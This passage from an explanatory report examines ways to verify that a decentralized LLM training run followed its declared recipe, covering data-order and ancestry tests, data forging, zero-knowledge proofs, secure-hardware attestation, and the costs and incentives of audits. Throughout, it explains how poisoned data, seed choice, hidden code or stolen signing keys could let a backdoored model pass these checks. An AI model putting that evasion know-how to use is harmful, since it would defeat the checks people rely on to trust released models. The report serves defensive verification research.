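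Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. They used about 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model, and the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test needs the training order and the probabilities the model assigns to text, which anyone with the weights can calculate. A rougher version works for someone who can only see which tokens the model predicts.

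Kuditipudi and colleagues also applied the test to pythia-2.8b-deduped, which was documented as trained on a version of the Pile, a large text collection, with duplicates removed. They found strong evidence, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that the model was trained on the version with duplicates. The false description was probably a mistake, but the model had been public for years, and researchers often used it to study how training works.

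For a run like Covenant-72B, a verifier could use the round number as the order if text was assigned to rounds at random. Covenant-72B switched to different data near the end, so the verifier would have to test each phase separately. If 5 million tokens were enough, the test would take one or two millionths of the training compute. An organizer who can't publish all the data could disclose the order of only some documents, such as those from Wikipedia, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest.

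But the organizer must fix the order before training. Otherwise it could rank the documents by how well the finished model predicts them and publish that ranking as the training order. The test would then find a strong correlation even though training didn't follow that order.

Choi and colleagues propose a way to prevent this. The trainer hashes every document, joins the hashes together with a random number it chooses, and hashes the result to get a seed that determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore the whole order. When new data arrive during a run, as they did in Covenant-72B's final phase, the trainer calculates a new seed for them.

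A strong test result shows that the model is related to the declared run, but it doesn't rule out other changes by the organizer. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test to identify models even after further training, and nearly all the fine-tuned models passed, so a backdoored version of the genuine Covenant-72B would probably pass too.

### Shared ancestors

Outsiders need no training data to check whether the starting weights are related to another model's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares two sets of weights to test whether the models share a random initialization or one was derived from the other.

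The main test relies on the numbering of a network's hidden units, the small calculators inside each layer. Renumbering the units and rearranging the weights to fit doesn't change the model's behavior, so the numbering in two models that started from separate random weights should match only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. A perfect match would happen by chance one time in six with three units, and about one time in 3.6 million with ten. Large models have thousands of units in each layer.

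Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values as low as 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number their software could represent. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens starting from Llama 2's weights. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and they found no relationship between the two even after 18 billion tokens.

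Someone can hide a model's ancestry from the main test by renumbering the model's units. Zhu and colleagues made a more robust version that works out the numbering separately from two parts of each layer and checks whether the two results agree. It also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs behaved like p-values.

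These tests work well for detecting a swapped base model. An outsider could compare Covenant-72B's final weights with its checkpoint at 420 billion tokens, which should reveal whether the organizer replaced the model with an unrelated one in between. This comparison requires no training data, update log or replay. Outsiders could also compare the earliest checkpoint with public models of similar size to check whether a run advertised as starting from scratch began from one of them.

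Outsiders can test whether two models are related only if they have the weights of both, so they could not match a release to a private starting model. The tests also treat a model as independent if it learned from another model's outputs but started from its own random weights. CrowdGPT published its starting file, so outsiders could test whether the eventual release descends from it. However, most of the related models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments shared a fully trained ancestor, and a random starting file may leave a fainter trace.

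### Can different data produce the same update?

An organizer that trained on documents it doesn't want to admit to using could keep the genuine checkpoints but rewrite the manifest to claim that other documents produced the same steps. Researchers call this data forging.

Different batches of data might produce the same training step because the step depends on the average gradient of a batch. For a single weight, two documents with gradients of 0.2 and 0.4 have the same average as two with gradients of 0.1 and 0.5. Matching the averages for billions of weights at once is far harder, but a verifier who tolerates small differences doesn't require an exact match.

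Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a series of checkpoints can't prove that a trainer avoided a given data point, which is a problem for companies that promise to remove someone's data from a model. They proved that if two batches come from the same source, their average gradients become more alike as the batches grow. With large enough batches, different data can therefore pass any check whose tolerance is above zero. They also tested a small image classifier by replacing the batches that contained a particular image. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the genuine ones by about 10⁻⁶ in total distance.

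In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used forged records to deny that a model had trained on particular images. By their standard, this worked for at least 98.8% of the images in one dataset and 87.8% in another. It failed for unusual images, which had no good substitutes.

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) replied that small errors matter. They found conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same step. Every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions, including ones that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. With further training, even a slight mismatch led to a clearly different model. They presented the test as a possible way to settle court cases over copyrighted training data.

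Their argument assumes that the verifier can demand an exact match. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is no longer available. They measured how much honest repetitions of a step differ and compared these differences with the errors that forging leaves. The table gives the approximate largest honest differences for one small image classifier on RTX 4090 and Tesla V100 GPUs.

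| Settings | Same type of GPU | Different type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

In 32-bit training, replacing an entire batch left errors at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, they were still about 100 times larger. Replacing only one example in a batch of 100 was easier to hide. In bfloat16, the resulting error was sometimes no larger than an honest difference, though it was much larger at other points in training.

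These results favor the verifier only if the tolerance is set correctly. A verifier who set it at 10⁻⁸ after testing on one GPU would reject honest work from the other. One who set it at 10⁻⁶ would accept errors about as large as those in Thudi and colleagues' large-batch forgeries, although the two experiments used different batch sizes. Large models also usually train in 16-bit formats, where the errors from forgeries were closest to the noise in honest training, and the largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had under 6 million weights.

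Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, under certain conditions, the volume of data points that could replace a given one within a tolerance ε shrinks at least as fast as ε raised to the power (*d* − *r*)/2. Here *d* is the number of dimensions in the data, and *r* is the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient. If *d* − *r* is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces the upper bound on this volume by a factor of 10⁵⁰. They infer that forged data would have to look unnatural and that statistical tests could find them. But a forger can search for substitutes instead of drawing data at random, so rarity alone doesn't make forging impossible. The theorem also assumes continuous data, whereas text consists of discrete tokens.

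Poisoned documents may be among the hardest to replace. Suliman and colleagues found that forging left larger errors when the model predicted the original example badly, and a model probably starts out bad at predicting text that teaches it a strange new behavior. Nobody in this dispute tested it on a language model as large as those now released.

An organizer can rule out most forging by committing to the data manifest before training and using Choi and colleagues' seed to order the data. Covenant-72B's organizers published no such commitment, so a manifest published now would deserve more suspicion.

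The difficulty of forgery also depends on whether the update log keeps each contributor's updates separate. If it does, a forger has to match each contributor's work. If only the combined weights survive, as could be the case for INTELLECT-1, the forger has to match an average over many more documents, which Thudi and colleagues' theory suggests is easier.

### Declared data and clean data

When a replay matches exactly, the verifier knows that the declared batch leads from one recorded state to the next. If the organizer also fixed the manifest in advance, undeclared text almost certainly played no part in that step. A match within a tolerance is weaker evidence, because a substituted document might change the result by less than the tolerance. Both results apply only to the steps that were replayed.

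Replay also can't establish where the text came from. Covenant-72B's final training phase included instructions and synthetic web text. A verifier with this data could confirm that contributors trained on it, but not who wrote the instructions or which model generated the synthetic text.

Replay also cannot show whether the data were clean. If the organizer declares the 250 poisoned documents as part of an instruction dataset, then their hashes will match the manifest, every step will replay correctly, and the model will show the expected traces of having trained on them.

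Someone has to examine the documents to find the poison. Comparing the manifest with a public dataset shows what the organizer added, but the public dataset may also contain poison, since much of it comes from web pages that anyone can write. Software can look for odd strings that recur across documents. The *ToxScreen* backdoors that make a model negative about a public figure would be harder to detect, because the training examples can look like ordinary opinions.

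Publishing the training text at least lets outsiders keep searching it after the release. With only hashes, they would need the organizer or an auditor to search it on their behalf.

The same distinction applies to a starting model. Zhu and colleagues' tests could confirm that Nous Research's version of Hermes 4 descends from Seed-OSS-36B, but not that Seed-OSS-36B was clean.

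## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware replace replay?

Neither cryptographic proofs nor secure hardware can yet replace replay for a large decentralized run. A cryptographic proof could cover every training step and take seconds to check, but researchers have produced such proofs only for small networks and for single steps of fine-tuning. Secure hardware can run a program at close to normal speed and sign a report of which program it ran. That report is reliable only if the machine's owner can't tamper with the chip, and in a decentralized run the owners are often the contributors whose work is being checked.

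### What a proof of training would show

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In *ZKBoost* (2026), which constructs such proofs for a method based on decision trees, a valid proof of training shows that the prover has a dataset and a model that the stated program derived from it. The proof reveals only commitments to the dataset and the model.

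The proof covers every step, so a dishonest trainer can't count on the verifier missing the steps they altered. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), swapping a training example, skipping an update or changing a setting would make the proof fail, except with negligible probability.

Checking is quick because a verifier can test a large calculation with a few random numbers. Suppose the prover claims that

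```
1 2     5 6     19 22
3 4  ×  7 8  =  43 50
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying the second matrix by them gives 17 and 23, and multiplying the first matrix by those gives 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143. If the prover had claimed 51 rather than 50, the last number would have been 145 instead of 143. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, this check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than repeating the matrix multiplication. Real proof systems apply related checks to committed numbers, so the verifier never sees the matrices.

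The check needs exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. Earlier systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this for running a finished model but not for training, where the aim is to prove that the GPUs performed a particular sequence of operations. The whole-number calculation would also produce slightly different weights from the published ones.

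For an open run, a cryptographic proof's quick verification is more useful than its secrecy. Covenant-72B's weights are public, and so is the web text that made up most of its training data. Outsiders would mainly benefit from not having to store contributors' training states or find matching GPUs. Secrecy can even hide poisoned data. An organizer could commit to a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents, train on it as declared, and publish a valid proof while outsiders see only the dataset's hash. The training program is harder to hide because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, it is part of what the verifier checks.

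A correct proof also doesn't establish who chose the random seed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) warn in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover who picks the seed can bias the model while running the right program on the right data. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoor also exploits control of the seed. Tan and colleagues instead prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, and the size of the statement they prove doesn't grow with the number of training steps. This works only for convex problems, where any solution that can't be improved by small changes is also the best overall. Training a language model isn't a convex problem, so the seed itself has to be secured.

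### Proofs of training so far

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved training steps for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights in under a second each, using batches of 64 small images. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, is hard to prove because additions and multiplications alone can't express it. The prover therefore also commits to the sign and size of each number and proves that they are consistent with the number. This separates the layers, so the prover can handle many layers and training steps at once instead of in order.

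*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 882 seconds per step for an image classifier of about the same size. The two times aren't directly comparable because the networks and batch sizes differ. Kaizen also combines the proofs of successive steps into a single proof of about 1.6 MB, which takes 0.13 seconds to check however long the training lasted.

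Covenant-72B's contributors took about 3.1 million local steps in total. At Kaizen's speed, one machine would need 88 years to prove that many steps, even for a model about 7,200 times smaller. Contributors could share the work, but each step of Covenant-72B would take far longer to prove.

VeriLoRA has reached a much larger model by proving less of the training. It uses LoRA, so each fine-tuning step changes only some small added matrices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it proves one step for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, in about 250 seconds on an A100. The proving time also depends on the batch size, and one Covenant-72B step processed about 393,000 tokens.

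Despite its title, *zkLLMPoT* proves a model's test score rather than how the model was trained. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the trainer can't adjust the model to do well on it. This is useful if the weights are secret, but anyone who has downloaded a model can measure its score directly. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their proof as a guarantee of provenance.

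| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion, nearly all unchanged | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The last figure is a total of separately measured or estimated operations, run on made-up numbers of the right dimensions.

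### Proving which model gave an answer

Proofs about running a finished model have advanced much further than proofs about training one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source prototype released in November. A company serving a model publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then proves that those weights produced each answer. Users could then detect whether the company had secretly switched to a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the answers.

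Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, currently the maximum, is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number of tokens when it handles many requests together.

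The team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the method's main security properties. These proofs don't guarantee that the paper, the machine-checked version and the running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

FlashProve links the answers a service returns to a committed set of weights, which is not one of the seven links behind a release. Someone using a hosted copy of Covenant-72B could confirm that the service runs the released file, provided that outsiders can match the commitment to that file. People who download the file and run it themselves don't need these proofs. The proofs don't cover how the weights were made, so they would be just as valid for a model with a backdoor.

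Proofs of this kind could also help reinforcement-learning runs such as INTELLECT-2. The TOPLOC proofs used there may not distinguish a checkpoint from the one before it, but a cryptographic commitment would, because it is tied to the exact value of every weight. However, contributors generate so many answers that proving more than a small sample would be impractical.

The speed doesn't carry over directly to training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as much harder to prove because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next. Even if proving training took only 72 times as much computing as the training itself, proving 1% of a run's updates would take 72% as much computing as the whole run, while replaying them would take 1%.

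### Proving only some of the steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose sampling to avoid most of that overhead. Their design, published in June 2026, is for governments that want to verify claims about the largest training runs without seeing a company's secrets.

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. An auditor picks random items from the dataset, and the trainer proves one complete training step on them.
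2. During training, the GPUs calculate Merkle roots of six intermediate results in every layer, at every step. The trainer publishes these roots in a hash chain.
3. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, record hashes of what the machines send one another. Without this independent record, the trainer could invent consistent intermediate results for training that never took place.
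4. The auditor later picks a step and some random entries in one of its results. The trainer repeats the step on ordinary GPUs and proves that the chosen entries match the published roots and follow from the declared operation, including the GPU's own rounding.

Most of the calculation stays outside the proof. The researchers estimate that proving therefore takes about 1/100,000 of the computation needed to repeat the whole calculation inside the proof.

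The auditor would check 4,605 entries of a result. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 10²⁰. But if the trainer altered one entry in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the sample would include it only 0.03% of the time, even if the auditor had picked the right step and matrix. The proof establishes whether the sampled entries are correct, but because it covers only a sample, a trainer who needs to change very little could again escape detection.

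The trainer can also set limits in advance, such as on total computation or the share of the data that a public classifier flags, and prove that the run stayed within them. A limit on flagged data wouldn't stop a few hundred poisoned documents, because they are a tiny share of a large run's data.

Nobody has tested the complete system, but its estimated cost to the trainer is about 2–10% of the training budget for a model with 405 billion weights, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this is the cost of deterministic training, extrapolated from the 7-billion-weight test. The researchers estimate that hashing intermediate results would add 0.5–1.5%, assuming better software than they have now. Their current version added 1.6–3.3%, which would bring the total to about 3–12%. They expect generating the proofs, which these totals exclude, to take a fraction of a percent of the training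 budget.

The paper forecasts a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if researchers make progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass of training for a model with at least a million weights. According to the paper, nobody has done this, and the whole protocol would need a redesign if it is impossible. Since zkDL and Kaizen both proved training steps for about 10 million weights, this claim presumably covers only proofs that follow the GPU's floating-point arithmetic.

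The design doesn't yet cover training across several data centers, so it can't verify decentralized runs. It also excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use only some of their weights for each token. If a contributor trains on one server with eight GPUs, a network tap can't record the data that the GPUs exchange inside the server. The traffic between contributors consists mainly of updates, which a run like Covenant-72B already makes public. Someone whom outsiders trust would also have to install and guard a tap at every contributor's site.

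Contributors could still use parts of the design by publishing Merkle roots of their intermediate results with each update and proving a sample of entries later. Keeping a 16-bit copy of the weights from each of the 30 steps in a round would take about 4.4 TB. The specification would also have to include compression and the store of unsent changes.

If this approach works, the combined proof would be about 200 KB, and anyone could check it years later without the original GPUs, the data or trust in a chip maker. That would be hard to match by other means. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also expect the approach to be ready sooner than custom verification chips, which they think would take six to ten years.

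### Signed reports from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Some recent GPUs have a similar mode. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running in such an environment.

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
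2. When the program loads, the chip hashes it.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash. The random number shows that the report is new.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

This basic report identifies the program, but not the data it used or the model it produced. Laminator (Duddu et al., 2024) shows how to add them. The program inside the protected area also hashes the dataset, training settings and finished model, and the signed report links these hashes. In a decentralized run, a contributor's report could similarly link the shared weights at the start of a round, the batches of data and the resulting update.

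Secure hardware has advantages over proofs and replay. It can cover every step instead of a sample, at close to normal speed, whether the program trains a mixture-of-experts model or does reinforcement learning. Companies already use it to run finished models. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes how Google's Private AI Compute gives a machine its credentials only after the machine's report matches Google's internal reference values. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Irregular published a design with similar aims, which Irregular describes as protecting model weights and users' data.

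These systems protect a company's secrets, and the company can keep the expected hashes private. To check a training run, outsiders would need the expected hash to be public, along with source code that reproducibly compiles to the program with that hash. As with exact replay, contributors could no longer adapt their training scripts freely.

The main weakness of secure hardware is physical access. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, warns that the technology requires trust in the chip maker and gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025, two research projects, WireTap and TEE.fail, recovered signing keys from protected areas of Intel processors with inexpensive equipment attached to the server. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran in a protected area. TEE.fail also showed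 that this can undermine attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. *OVIG* cites further research on weaknesses in AI programs that run on trusted hardware and calls attestation an incomplete basis for trust.

A contributor who owns the server can open it in private and take as long as necessary, whereas an attacker at a guarded data center first has to get to the server. One recovered key might be enough to sign false reports for many updates, until the chip maker found out and revoked it. Special enclosures can make tampering harder or leave evidence of it, but someone would have to inspect them at each of Covenant-72B's 70 or more participants. Contributors who rent machines from a large cloud company usually can't open them, so their reports deserve more trust, but verification then depends on a few large companies.

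Attestation is better suited to what the organizer does after the run, such as training a chat version. An organizer could do this training on attested machines rented from an independent cloud company. The machines would produce a signed report linking the last shared weights and a published set of examples to the released chat model. Outsiders could then check this link without replaying the training, if they trust the chip maker and believe the cloud company didn't help the organizer cheat.

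### The case for replay

Some researchers prefer replay even where secrecy is essential and the stakes are high. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a system for an agreement between rival governments. Network taps would record hashes of all traffic between AI machines, and the machines' owner would keep the full records. Inspectors would later choose random samples to be rerun in an isolated facility, which would release only the result. Cankaya prefers replay for this step and keeps proofs as a second option in case they mature.

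Cankaya rejects any design that depends on a chip both sides must trust, because neither government could rule out tampering during manufacture. Instead, several machines from different supply chains repeat each check, and the two sides compare the results. Neither side then has to trust any one chip maker, but the system still needs guards, cameras and inspections at each site.

An open decentralized run can use replay without most of those precautions. If the data and code are public, little needs to be kept secret. Anyone with suitable GPUs can repeat a training step on machines they choose, so outsiders who distrust one verifier can ask another.

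Replay has also taken far less computing in the few direct comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues repeated a test from an early proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The proof had taken 72 seconds, including training, and 350 MB, while their training and replay together took 7 seconds and 106 KB. In *OVIG*'s own tests, Srivastava and colleagues' method needed 4.75 times as much extra computing as *OVIG*, though *OVIG* doesn't require an exact match.

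The methods can also support one another. If contributors submit attested reports and outsiders replay a random 1% of the updates, someone who forges reports with a stolen signing key must also avoid being caught by the replays.

Neither cryptographic proofs nor secure hardware can verify a past run whose contributors kept too few records. A chip can sign a report only while the program is running, and a prover needs the same private training state as a verifier who replays the steps. A Covenant-72B contributor who still had enough records to prove an update could publish them for replay instead.

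## Which dishonest releases would be caught, and what would it cost?

The checks in earlier sections can catch an organizer who departs from the declared training recipe, but not one who declares a harmful recipe and follows it. For a run the size of Covenant-72B, replaying 1% of the training would take one machine with eight GPUs about eight days, which is far less compute than the training itself used. Storing the records would cost more than the replay, and someone would have to be willing to do the checking.

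### Seven false releases

The tables below set seven kinds of false release against six checks. They assume that the organizer committed to the necessary records before anyone chose what to check, that cryptographic proofs work for models this large (so far they don't), and that nobody has tampered with the chips. The "harmful update" is one that the organizer trained on undeclared text and logged under an invented contributor's name.

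| False release | Hashes | Update log | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped final file | Caught if contributors kept the last round's hash | Caught: the rebuilt weights differ from the file | Caught if the verifier always replays the last steps |
| Undeclared post-run stage | Partly: a mismatch shows that the weights changed after the run, but not how | Partly: the log ends when the run ends | Caught if the verifier can replay every declared stage in full |
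| Harmful update | Missed: the hash matches the harmful update | Missed: the rebuild includes it like any other | Caught if it is in the sample: the declared data lead to a different update |
| Biased selection of updates | Missed: hashes fix which updates counted, not why | Caught if the log includes rejected updates and the verifier repeats the scoring | Missed: each selected update replays correctly |
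| Poisoned but declared data | Missed: the poison is in the manifest | Missed: updates contain no text | Missed: every step replays correctly |
| Published code with a hidden function | Missed: the hash matches the published code | Missed, unless the function is in the combining code and the verifier writes a separate version | Missed: the verifier runs the same code |
| Starting model with a backdoor | Missed: the file is the one the organizer named | Missed: the rebuild starts from that model | Missed: the replay starts from that model |

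| False release | Data and ancestry tests | Proofs | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped final file | Partly: an unrelated model fails, but an edited copy of the real one passes | Caught: the proof covers a different file | Caught: the signed report has a different hash |
| Undeclared post-run stage | Mostly missed: a short stage leaves faint traces of text the verifier doesn't have | Caught if the proof runs through to the released file | Caught if the declared stages ran on attested machines |
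| Harmful update | Mostly missed: a few hundred documents are too few to notice | Caught: the declared data can't give a valid proof | Caught, unless the machine's owner has broken into the chip |
| Biased selection of updates | Missed: the selected updates may all come from declared data | Caught only if the proof covers the scoring | Caught only if the validator also ran on attested hardware |
| Poisoned but declared data | Missed: the model did train on the declared text | Missed: the proven statement is true | Missed: the report is true |
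| Published code with a hidden function | Missed: the tests look at text and ancestry | Missed: the proof covers the program, hidden function included | Missed: the report identifies the program, not its purpose |
| Starting model with a backdoor | Missed: a test can confirm which model it is, but not that it is clean | Missed, unless the proof covers that model's own training | Missed, unless attested machines trained that model too |

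Replay is the only check available today that has a good chance of catching an update trained on secret data, and only if that update is in the sample chosen for replay. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, points out that a trainer can also record an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints but take many more, all on poisoned data. Only replaying the training between those checkpoints would expose this. In a run like Covenant-72B, compression and rescaling limit how far one such update can move the shared weights.

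Checks that need less computation did poorly against small, targeted changes. *OVIG* tested an attack limited to changes that would pass a version of Choi and colleagues' memorization test. The attack still altered 86% of the chosen answers, the same share as with no check. Under a version of the test that compares several providers' results, it altered 64%. These were fine-tuning experiments with *OVIG*'s own versions of both tests, so the percentages may not carry over to a large run.

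*PoTS* (2025) describes a method for catching backdoors during training. An auditor checks each step against the previous checkpoint, with a tolerance based on repeated honest training. The reported tests poisoned 10% to 75% of a batch. One poisoned sequence in a Covenant-72B contributor's batch of 192 would be about 0.5%, which is below the tested range.

No check in the tables can establish who is behind a contributor's name, so an organizer who trained the model honestly but under twenty invented names would pass every check.

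### A harmful recipe, faithfully followed

Poisoned data, hidden code and a backdoored starting model get past these checks because the checks compare what happened with what the organizer declared, and here the two agree. Berghoff, who works at Germany's federal office for information security, pointed out in 2020 that verified training shows that the trainer used the declared data, but someone still has to check those data for manipulation. The code and starting weights also have to be checked, and each needs a different kind of review.

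**Code.** Reviewers have to read the training program and its libraries, compile the program themselves where they can, and examine the network's design. Jia and colleagues say their replication method can't detect backdoors built into a model's architecture, or into the software and hardware under it. An outsider can check the step that combines updates by writing a separate program from the published formula and comparing the results. Doing this for all of training is harder, because two correct programs may round differently.

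Reviewers should check the training data starting from the original text, not the files that contributors received, because an organizer could add poison while converting the text to tokens. Lidin and colleagues converted all the Covenant-72B text in advance and put the results in online storage, from which contributors downloaded their share. Honest contributors would train on poisoned files without knowing. To rule this out, an outsider can download the public dataset, repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

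The remaining case is poison in the public dataset itself. Berghoff describes detection methods that group training examples by their content or by how the network processes them, but judges them unreliable against more sophisticated attacks. A language model could also read the whole dataset. With a model of 1 billion weights, this would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, or three and a half days on eight B200 GPUs at 40% utilization. But the run used about 650 million documents, at about 1,700 tokens each. If the model wrongly flagged one in 10,000, people would have to check 65,000 harmless documents, which would take one person about half a year at a minute each.

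Jia and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, someone can plant a backdoor just by reordering clean data. The organizer should therefore commit to the data first, then use a public random number to set its order.

**Starting weights.** If the weights are random numbers from a known seed, reviewers only have to check that the organizer didn't try many seeds and pick a convenient one. Setting the seed from a public random number prevents this too. If the run starts from another group's model, reviewers have to ask the same seven questions about that model, usually with fewer records. Scanning it for backdoors is worthwhile but can't prove that it has none.

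### The cost of checking a 72-billion-weight run

The estimate below is for a repeat of Covenant-72B in which the organizer and contributors kept proper records. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model has 72.7 billion weights and trains on 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training takes 4.8 × 10²³ operations.
- A B200 GPU can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and training uses 40% of that.
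- Renting a B200 costs $5 an hour, and storage costs $15 per terabyte per month. These are round figures, and the results scale with them.
- Verifiers replay 1% of the main run, chosen at random, and all of the chat training.
- Exact repetition slows training by 1.6% to 8.2%, the range that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on a model with 7 billion weights.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
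| Training the base model, for comparison | 148,000 GPU-hours | $741,000 |
| Slowdown for exact repetition | 1.6–8.2% | $12,000–61,000 |
| Replaying 1% of the main run | 8 days on eight GPUs | $7,400 |
| Replaying all the chat training | 10 days on eight GPUs | $10,000 |
| Memorization tests on a sample of the text | 1.3% of training compute | $9,600 |
| Storing the accepted updates for a year | 208 TB | $37,000 |
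| Storing the sampled training states for three months | 900 TB | $41,000 |

The total is $117,000 to $166,000, or 16% to 22% of the cost of training. It leaves out staff, network charges and the review of code and data.

The slowdown costs more than the replay because it applies to every step, while the verifier repeats only one step in a hundred. The low end is more likely here because the test behind it used Covenant-72B's sequence length and divided the model among eight GPUs in much the same way. Making different types of GPU produce the same results would be far more expensive. The smallest training slowdown that Arun and colleagues report for their software, 67%, would add about $500,000.

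Forty percent utilization may be optimistic. Covenant-72B's contributors had 20 minutes for each round of 30 steps, which works out at about 24% of the chips' peak speed, though some may have finished early and waited. At that pace, replaying 1% takes 13 days instead of eight, and the other computing costs rise by about two thirds. (The earlier estimate of two weeks used the higher count of updates.)

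Verifiers could avoid most of the storage for training states by checking during the run. At 21 minutes per round, 6,190 rounds take 91 days, so one machine could replay the sample as the run progressed and delete each state after using it. It would need to download about 930 megabits per second throughout.

Contributors' upload speeds are a tighter limit. Lidin and colleagues assume 110 megabits per second, at which sending one 873 GB training state takes almost 18 hours. A contributor who took part in every round would have to do this about once every 35 hours, on top of uploading normal updates. Contributors who rent machines in large data centers could manage it more easily than those with ordinary connections.

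### Who would check?

Volunteers could do the least demanding work. Comparing hashes takes minutes, and a group could divide up the rebuild from the update log. But few volunteers have eight B200s to spare for a week, and volunteers have no duty to continue if they lose interest.

A foundation, a government or a company that wants to use the model could pay an auditor. At these prices, an audit costs less than many organizations would lose by deploying a backdoored model. But everyone benefits from the result, so each user would prefer that someone else paid. Sampling also keeps the price down. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that repeated every training run in full would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

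Srivastava and colleagues suggest that after an auditor finds a mismatch, a client could refuse the model, take legal action against the trainer, or dispute the finding if another auditor disagrees. People who download a free model can refuse it, but may have no contract to sue under.

The third possibility is to pay a committee to check the training and require a deposit from the trainer. In *OVIG*, the trainer loses money from the deposit if a sampled interval fails the check, and part of that money goes to the committee. The less the committee checks, the larger the deposit has to be. For a small fine-tuning job, checking 1% of the intervals cost the committee $1.24 and required a deposit of $2,436. Checking 5% cost $6.20 and required $493, and checking 10% cost $12.40 and required $256.

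Such deposits work well against trainers who want to save computing, because the savings are limited. A backdoor may be worth much more. Suppose it is worth $1 million to the organizer, and ignore false alarms and any savings on computing. By *OVIG*'s formula, the reward and deposit at risk must together exceed

(1 − *p*) × $1 million / *p*

where *p* is the chance of detection. With 300 false updates and a 1% sample, *p* is about 95%, and $53,000 is enough. With a single false update, *p* is 1%, and the sum is $99 million. No organizer of an open run is likely to put up that much.

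An honest volunteer could also lose a deposit because of a faulty GPU. Chips occasionally make errors without reporting them, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing these errors from cheating as an unsolved problem.

### Why checkers stop checking

If the checks work, rational trainers stop cheating. Checkers then find no cheating, and those paid to report a result can save money by reporting "success" without running the check. Once they all do this, cheating is safe again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

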